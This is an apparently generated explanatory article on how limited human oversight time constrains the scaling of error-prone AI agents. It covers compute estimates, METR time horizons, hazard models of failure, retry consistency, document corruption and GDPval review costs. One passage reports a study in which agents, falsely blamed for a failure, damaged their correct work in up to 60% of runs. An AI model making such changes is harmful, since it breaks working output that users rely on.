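# Human oversight capacity as a limit on scaling unreliable AI workers

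## What does it mean that AI workers are limited by supervisors rather than chips?

Human oversight capacity is the total time people can spend directing and checking AI systems, weighted by their skill at it. It matters economically because a company can copy an AI model but not an employee. A model is a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. If each copy did a person's job, a workforce could grow as fast as the supply of chips.

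The claim that supervisors rather than chips are the limit applies to models of roughly present ability. These models make mistakes, quite often in work that looks finished, so every running instance takes up some human time. A company that doubles its instances without adding supervisors gets twice the output but less than twice the usable output. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue for a strong version of the claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which "human verification bandwidth" is the binding constraint on economic growth. Others hold that AI systems can review each other's work, in which case checking capacity would grow with chips too.

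### What an AI worker does and what people still do

An AI worker, which engineers usually call an agent, is one running copy of a model that carries out tasks with tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop it runs in. The model produces a plan, the software around it carries out an action such as running a program, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Repeating this loop lets the system try another route when one fails. The software can also halt at set points until a person approves the next action.

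Running a copy takes computation because the model reads and writes text in tokens (short words or pieces of words), and each token requires arithmetic on a chip. Hardware is usually compared with the H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that running a model on one H100 for about half an hour produces the equivalent of an hour of expert human labor. The estimate is based on older models and covers only tasks that those models could already solve.

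Suppose a manager wants an AI worker to add a new payment method to an online shop. Somebody has to specify which cards and currencies to accept and what happens when a payment fails. Gaps in the instructions turn up midway, and the AI worker will guess unless a person fills them. When the code arrives, somebody has to check it and either repair any mistakes or send it back with an explanation. Oversight includes all the time people spend on these steps. Checking is often the largest part, but a badly specified job can take more of people's time than a careful check.

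In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up. A November follow-up under the same title reported that agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The success rate also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. This matters for oversight because a supervisor can deal with a crashed copy in seconds, but has to read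 work that looks finished properly to find out whether it is.

### The two-term relation

The claim comes down to a comparison of two ratios:

**working copies = the smaller of (chips available ÷ chips per copy) and (supervisor hours available ÷ oversight hours per copy)**

"Working" here means producing output that somebody can rely on. A company can run more copies of an AI than its supervisors can oversee, but the extra work then either piles up unread or reaches users unchecked.

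A hypothetical firm has 1,000 H100s and 50 supervisors, who can each spend six hours a day on oversight, or 300 hours in total. A copy of the AI working at human pace occupies half a chip, as in Milkweed's estimate, so the hardware can run 2,000 copies.

If the copies match invoices to orders, and a program catches most mismatches, each copy might need three minutes of human attention a day. The supervisors could then supervise 6,000 copies, but the chips can run only 2,000, so two thirds of the supervisors' time goes unused. Buying another 1,000 chips would double the firm's output.

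Suppose the same copies now write new software features, and each needs 90 minutes of oversight per day. The 300 hours of supervision are enough for 200 copies, which use 100 chips and leave 900 idle. Adding chips would not increase output. Hiring 50 more supervisors would double it, and so would cutting oversight per copy from 90 minutes to 45.

With 300 hours of supervision a day spread over 2,000 copies, the firm can give each copy nine minutes. If each copy needs more than that, the firm is limited by supervisors rather than chips; if it needs less, chips are the limit. Which limit applies can therefore change with the tasks the firm gives the model, even if the model stays the same.

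OpenAI's staff figures give a rough idea of how much time real users have to oversee agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news account of the November post, reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, where an agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day on oversight could give each agent workday about 84 minutes. The true figure must be lower, since researchers also do other things. The 5.7 figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' running time produced usable work.

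Chips still cost money in this setting. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October at list prices, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. Over 250 working days, the median would come to $600,000 a year. List prices overstate what the computation costs OpenAI, but a bill this large is a reason not to treat hardware as a negligible term in the relation.

### How many copies today's chips could run

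*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the best-documented estimate: about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Each "digital worker" produces as much per day as a human does in a workday, counting only tasks the model can do.

Epoch first estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100 chips for running models rather than training them, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages and their likely length, was about 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

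Converting tokens into workers is the less certain step. People think at around 380 words a minute, which Epoch converts to 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 80 million people. But a model may need far more tokens than a person for the same job. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The 7 million estimate combines both methods. An older method divides the available computation by an estimate of how much a human brain performs, and gives about 100,000 workers.

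01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. It assumes that each one produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, and that commercial services keep half their capacity free for peaks. One of its three methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI providers, so it measures current purchases, which may be well short of what the chips could do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a much looser upper bound. It estimates the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents, which at half a chip per copy could run 40 million copies at once if every chip were used to run models rather than train them.

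These estimates differ by large factors and count somewhat different things, but even 400,000 digital workers would plainly be too many for the AI companies' own staff to oversee. Epoch puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, which would mean 40 digital workers for every employee.

Customers do most of the oversight of AI workers. For example, the person who asks ChatGPT a question also reads the answer. If 7 million digital workers each needed an hour of oversight a day, and a supervisor could manage six hours, they would need about 1.2 million supervisors, which is not many in a world economy. So human hours in general are not scarce at today's scale. The claim that supervisors are the limit is plausible where checking takes skill that few people have, and it becomes even more plausible if the number of copies grows much faster than the number of people able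 to judge their work.

### How long a task one copy can finish

How much attention a copy needs depends heavily on how long it can work before something goes wrong. The standard measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, defined the same way for an 80% success rate, is much shorter. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, so a copy with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes.

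In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the spring of 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours.

METR qualified the larger number by warning that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that this was because the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and they can't be used to measure the upper limit of a model that passes nearly all of them.

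On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title still describes those capabilities as "harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure presumably refers to a 50% success rate, the one behind METR's headline numbers. Because the figure is second-hand, it is best read as an order of magnitude.

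A one-week time horizon doesn't imply that a model can work unsupervised for a week, because half the attempts at tasks of that length fail and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. The tasks are also easier to check than most work. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law, for example, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. For its update, METR tried some tasks that are harder to check. It asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

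Using data from inside the companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon on tasks that staff actually hand to agents at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark extrapolations for current models are 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly six to nine hours. Part of the gap arises because METR's timings come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, so the raw number is lower. The company data seem the better guide for planning supervision because they describe the work that people actually have to check.

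The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings below 30 minutes are weak evidence about the pace of later ones.

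### Three claims that people run together

"Supervisors are the limit" can mean that each person can keep only a fixed number of copies productively at work, however good the copies become. If this number, the supervision span, is fixed, output grows only in proportion to the number of supervisors. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press summary of Catalini's argument, comes close to this view when it describes checking time as "fixed by biology". But even if reading speed is fixed, the span can grow, because a supervisor can read less of each copy's work once errors become rare. Catalini and colleagues also assume that the capacity to verify can grow, since they want firms to invest in tools and training that raise it.

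The supervision span can also rise as copies become more reliable, because each one needs less attention. If better models cut the invented firm's oversight on software features from 90 minutes per copy to 15, its 50 supervisors could handle 1,200 copies instead of 200, though supervision would still limit the firm before chips did. Whether supervisors stay the scarce input then depends on how fast oversight time per copy falls compared with how fast the number of copies the firm can run grows. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the number of copies a budget can run grew at that pace, oversight per copy would have to fall about 13-fold a year for the same supervisors to handle them all.

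OpenAI's figures fit a rise in the number of agents one person can supervise better than a fixed limit. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agent running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran 16 or more. But researchers may not use all the work their agents produce, so the number of agents each can supervise productively may have grown much less.

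The boldest claim is that AI systems could remove the supervision limit by reviewing each other's work so well that no person has to. Oversight per copy would then fall to zero, the second ratio would drop out of the relation, and output would grow with chips alone. Catalini and colleagues reject this shortcut because models share blind spots, so a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the first. People would also still have to specify each job, and if that took only one minute per copy per day, the invented firm's supervisors would have no time left at 18,000 copies.

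## How do errors accumulate over a long task?

A long task has more chances for error than a short one, and a wrong assumption in the first hour can spoil all the work that follows. The simplest way to quantify this is to treat a task as a chain of steps.

### Independent steps

If an AI worker gets each step right with probability p, and a task has n steps, its chance of completing the whole task is

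**success = pⁿ**

An AI worker that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. To finish 99% of its 100-step tasks, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), drawing on theoretical work by Sinha and colleagues, points out that the length of the task a model can finish at a fixed success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it gives the model an even chance of finishing 693 steps, about ten times as many.

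The formula assumes that every error ruins the task, that the AI worker never repairs one, and that errors occur independently. If the worker repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Clustering can raise the success rate just as much. If one task in ten has an error rate of 10% per step and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but 90% of 100-step tasks succeed and the rest almost always fail.

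### A constant hazard rate

Most real work doesn't divide into countable steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. His model gives each AI worker a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of fatal failure in the next minute of work is the same however far it has come. The minutes are those a skilled person would need for the task, as in METR's time horizons. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

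**success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)**

If an AI worker's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. A worker with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the same assumption, the worker's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

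Ord laid exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, and an exponential curve predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit looks worse for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's (2026) note on its modeling choices gives it an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.17, after an adjustment for errors in the human timings.

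Human performance did not fit the constant-hazard model even in 2025. The testers in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the testers still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, an arithmetic slip that understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also noted that pooling testers of different ability would produce the same pattern.

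### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in the statistics of how long things last before they fail:

**success = exp(−(task length ÷ λ)^k)**

The scale λ is the task length at which the success rate has dropped to 37%. The shape k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, and the formula reduces to Ord's. It falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out.

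Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6, and a k of about 0.37 for humans. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. Better models had a longer λ, but k hardly changed. Increasing λ alone multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the 99% horizon remains the same tiny fraction of the 50% horizon.

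Ord conceded the point on 4 February 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. It should therefore have had a lower, more human k, but its k was similar to that of other models, and he suspected this was due to noise.

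The table applies both models to a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column keeps this horizon but uses the human value of k.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 38% |

The curves cross at 16 hours, where each gives a 50% success rate. With k at 0.6, the AI worker has a 12% chance of failing in the first hour, but if it survives eight hours, its chance of failing in the ninth is only about 3%. Under a constant hazard, the chance of failing is 4% in every hour. A lower k therefore means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. When METR published the note, its suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the bottom row is extrapolation.

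A firm that delegates 1,000 one-hour tasks a day should expect about 42 failures under a constant hazard and about 123 under the Weibull curve.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, in which success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^β), where β sets how steeply success drops with length. Hamilton found it fit slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly coincide for tasks around the 50% horizon, where most of the information lies, but differ more for much shorter or longer tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull fit put the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic value, and there wasn't enough data to tell which was right. He leaned slightly toward the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data.

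With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. Twenty times that would be about 17 minutes. At the same k, an AI worker would need a 50% horizon of about 1,160 hours to do one-hour tasks with 99% success, compared with 69 hours under a constant hazard.

The factor of twenty isn't stable either. METR fitted both curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results and published the 50% and 80% horizons for each. Extending those curves to 99% gives horizons of roughly 70 seconds for the log-logistic and 40 seconds for the Weibull, which differ by a factor of less than two. The formulas may therefore disagree less for newer models, but I put little weight on either number because both depend on a few failures on very easy tasks.

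METR showed how sensitive the fit is by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A model that fails at least 1% of even its shortest tasks has no 99% horizon.

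It would take a great deal of testing to distinguish a model with a 99% success rate from one with a 98% success rate. In 300 runs, the first fails three times on average and the second six times, a difference that chance can easily produce. METR usually runs each task about eight times, so one task with a faulty scoring program could add eight failures. The human timings are also rough, and METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

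When a person reads the output, a wrong guess about reliability wastes some reading time. When an agent runs unattended, each failure takes effect, and nobody counts the failures unless somebody samples the work afterwards. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The decision to leave work unattended therefore depends on the part of the curve that researchers know least about.

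### Does the hazard really fall within a task?

METR's later Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.66. That agrees well with Hamilton's values. In another later analysis, Zhao accepts the shape of such curves but disputes what they show about a single task.

The dispute arises because a horizon curve pools many tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours, each with a constant hazard. Overall, 27% of attempts fail within the first hour, but between the fourth and eighth hours only about 6% of the surviving attempts fail each hour. The rate falls because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed and those that remain are mostly at the easy ones, not because any AI worker becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord raised this possibility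 in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within every task.

Repeated runs of the same task can show how the hazard changes within it. Under a constant hazard, completing a task twice without failure is as hard as completing one task of twice the length. More generally, in Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, which is about three times as long when k is 0.6 and about 1.4 times when k is 2. Comparing the success curve for one run with the curve for two runs therefore gives an estimate of k within a task.

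Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no model with evidence of k below 1. In the newer data, the estimates for ten frontier models ranged from about 1.3 to 2.8, and nine of the ten confidence intervals were entirely above 1. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1.9. But when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, all ten intervals were consistent with a constant hazard (k = 1).

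This is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, though the author reports checking the proofs and results. The estimates assume that runs of a task are independent and that an eight-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for seven more hours. METR's data can't show whether the second assumption holds, because nobody has run the same task at several lengths. A k above 1 might mean that errors compound within a task, or that tasks become harder for models faster than they become longer for people.

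Hamilton's k is still the better guide to how many tasks of a given length a batch of AI workers will finish. But it doesn't justify a supervisor's decision to stop watching a particular worker because it has been running for hours. The gap between models and humans is also less informative than it looked, because the human curve combines results from different people as well as different tasks.

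### Why running a task again may not help

If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts at a task would have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success. If half the tasks always succeeded and half always failed, the average success rate would still be 50%, but retrying a failed task would achieve nothing. A model that misreads an instruction or lacks a needed fact is likely to fail the same way each time.

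Failures in METR's data appear to be partly systematic. Zhao reports that in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría on the task length at which four runs in a row have an even chance of all succeeding. On the newer METR tasks, that length was about 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas independent failures at a constant hazard would have made it four times shorter.

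*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a benchmark on which Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of the runs. If each run had independently had that chance of passing, about 66% of the tasks would have passed at least once and almost none would have passed all five times. In fact, 24 tasks (28%) passed at least once, and 12 of those passed every time. Repeated attempts solved some tasks that a single run could have missed, but 63 tasks remained unsolved.

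Luck plays a larger role when tasks are near the limit of a model's ability. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model that the researchers chose because they expected it to be unreliable. The model passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so someone who saw only that score would have thought the model consistent.

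Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency more broadly by running 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. Their consistency score is 1 if all runs of a task succeed or all fail, and it falls toward 0 as the split approaches even; four successes in five give 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

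Part of the variation arises very early. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times on each of 500 programming tasks and found that identical runs diverged within the first few percent of their text. A retry can therefore take a different path and succeed where an earlier attempt failed through bad luck. But a person or a program still has to recognize the successful attempt, and if neither can, the retry only adds to the work that needs checking.

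### What long delegated workflows do to a document

The METR tasks end in a pass or a fail. Much office work instead consists of repeated changes to the same file, where an error stays in the file without stopping the work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on this kind of work, using real documents from 52 professional fields.

The researchers gave each model an edit and then its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference measures damage, and the researchers needed no human graders. They chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and wrote a separate program for each field to compare the final document's contents with the original's.

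The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50%. Python programming was the exception, and 17 models completed it without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top model, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Large, rare failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A typical run had several nearly perfect round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. A supervisor who spot-checks two or three intermediate versions may therefore see nothing wrong.

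Early performance was also a poor guide to later performance. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both retained about 91% after two edits. With a constant loss per step they would have finished level, but after 20 edits GPT-5 retained 48% and Kimi K2.5 retained 64%. Losses also tended to slow. GPT-5.4 retained 94.3% after the first round trip. At that rate it would have retained 56% after ten, but it retained 71.5%. This resembles Hamilton's falling hazard, but Zhao's objection applies here too, because the average pools easy fields such as Python with hard ones such as music notation. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 had fallen below 60% after 100 edits and was still declining.

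The setup probably exaggerates the damage in some respects. The models handled each edit in a separate session, nobody checked the file between edits, and few people ask for an edit only to reverse it. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their scores by about six points on average, but Laban and colleagues didn't test a carefully engineered system. Models had also improved quickly. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7% of the content.

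### Recovering from errors

An AI worker can keep errors from accumulating if it notices its mistakes and undoes them. Mistakes are often easier to notice in programming, because a faulty program may crash or fail a test. A wrong figure in a merged ledger produces no such signal, which may partly explain why the models handled Python so much better.

Even in programming, an error can go unnoticed for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 1,794 annotated coding runs in which the first error typically occurred early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then the AI worker may have built many correct steps on a false assumption. It has to trace the symptom back to the cause and redo everything that depends on it, and some actions, such as sending a message to a customer, can't be undone. A person who takes over the repair has to do the same search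 through a longer record.

Attempts at repair can also break things that worked. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent had finished its work correctly and then received a message wrongly blaming that work for a later failure. Across 14 recent models, the false accusation led to damage in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often made the harmful change after finding evidence that their original work was right. When the researchers replayed the runs with an added check on the agent's actions, the harm fell by 74%. A human or model reviewer that raises false alarms can therefore make the work worse as well as use up time.

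## What does it cost to check an AI's work, and how much does the checker catch?

AI workers often fail without any visible sign, so somebody usually has to check their output before relying on it. The review fraction is the time needed to check a piece of work divided by the time a person would need to do it by hand, which makes checking time comparable across jobs. A contract that takes a lawyer four hours to draft and one hour to check has a review fraction of 0.25. At a review fraction of 1, delegation saves no time even if the AI makes no mistakes.

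A reviewer can lower the fraction by reading less carefully, so it means little without knowing how many errors the review catches. Researchers have mostly measured the two separately.

### What an expert's review costs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the broadest measurements of review time. Its benchmark is built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. The deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and customer-support replies. Experts in the same occupation compared each model's deliverable with one by a human expert, without knowing which was which.

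The cost estimates cover 220 of the tasks. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) to do one by hand, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. An expert grader needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a deliverable. The review fraction is therefore 0.27 in time and 0.24 in money. A second table in the same paper lists an average completion time of 9.5 hours for these tasks, which would lower the review fraction in time to 0.19.

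### How a 100-fold speedup becomes 12%

OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, quoted in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), claimed that frontier models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". That claim compares the model's running time with the expert's working time and leaves out everything people do afterwards. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert, which implies about four and a half minutes per task. By this measure GPT-4o was the fastest of OpenAI's models, at 327 times the speed of an expert, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 12.5% of the time.

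Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also estimated how long the whole job takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

**expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H**

GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes to run on a task, reviewing its output takes 109 minutes, and doing the task by hand takes 404 minutes. Graders rated 39% of GPT-5's deliverables better than the human expert's, so the expert has to redo 61% of the tasks. The expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 over doing it by hand. The same calculation in dollars reduces the cost from $361 to about $307, a ratio of 1.18.

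The expert could also give the model up to n attempts before taking over:

**expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H**

The first part is the expected time spent on attempts and reviews. The second is the chance that all n attempts fail, multiplied by the time to do the task by hand. With two attempts, GPT-5's speedup rises to about 1.21. If the expert keeps retrying until an attempt succeeds, the second part is zero and the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w. GPT-5 then needs 2.6 attempts on average and the job takes 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. The expert spends about 280 of those minutes on review.

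| Model | Win rate | Model's running time only | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A number below 1 means that using the model takes longer than working by hand. An expert who insisted on a good result from GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average and spend more than 14 hours reviewing them.

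If GPT-5 won every comparison, the expert would never have to redo anything, but the job would still take 113.5 minutes, almost all of it review, and the speedup would be 3.6. Lijo identifies this ceiling as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. Even cutting the model's running time to zero would only raise the ceiling to 3.7. As long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable, adding more AI workers can't raise output per expert beyond that limit.

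### What the estimate leaves out

The 109 minutes are grading time, and an ordinary review may take more or less time. Graders had to compare deliverables and justify their rankings in detail, which a manager who only wants to know whether a report is usable would skip. They also had to learn the task, which the manager who commissioned the work would already know. But they had a competing deliverable to compare with, which can make an omission easier to spot.

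The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions. GDPval's prompts contain all the context the model needs, and someone has to write them. GPT-5 did worse with prompts cut to 42% of their original length, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. An expert who saves time on the instructions may therefore spend it redoing failed work.

The strict standard for acceptance, by contrast, lowers the estimated speedup, because a deliverable that falls slightly short of a 14-year veteran's work may still be good enough to use. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and most often judged them acceptable but subpar. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including 3% as catastrophic. If an expert redid only those, at most 18% of all tasks would need redoing, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, and the speedup would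 rise to 2.2. The choice of standard affects the result more than the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5 does.

Human work is often reviewed too, but the estimate doesn't include that time. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes on each deliverable that a colleague produced by hand, GPT-5's speedup with one attempt would be 1.20 instead of 1.12, and the ceiling would be 4.5 instead of 3.6.

The win rate is an average over all tasks, but models won less often on longer ones. The tasks an expert has to redo are therefore longer than average, so the true saving is probably smaller than the formula implies. The estimate for repeated attempts also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, but METR's data suggest that a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula is too harsh on repeated attempts, because an expert would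 improve the prompt after each failure and review faster with practice.

The most doubtful assumption is that the expert reviews perfectly, rejecting every inferior deliverable and accepting every superior one. Two of GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time. Missing problems also makes the model look faster, because accepted work isn't redone. If the reviewer wrongly accepted half of the deliverables that should have failed, GPT-5's measured speedup would rise from 1.12 to about 1.7. This may have happened in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo cites. Management consultants who were given an AI model for a task just beyond its ability finished faster than a control group but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

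### What newer models change

All the models in these estimates date from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of the benchmark, called GDPval-AA v2. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra should win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. At its highest effort setting, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra may have scored lower because it stopped work sooner.

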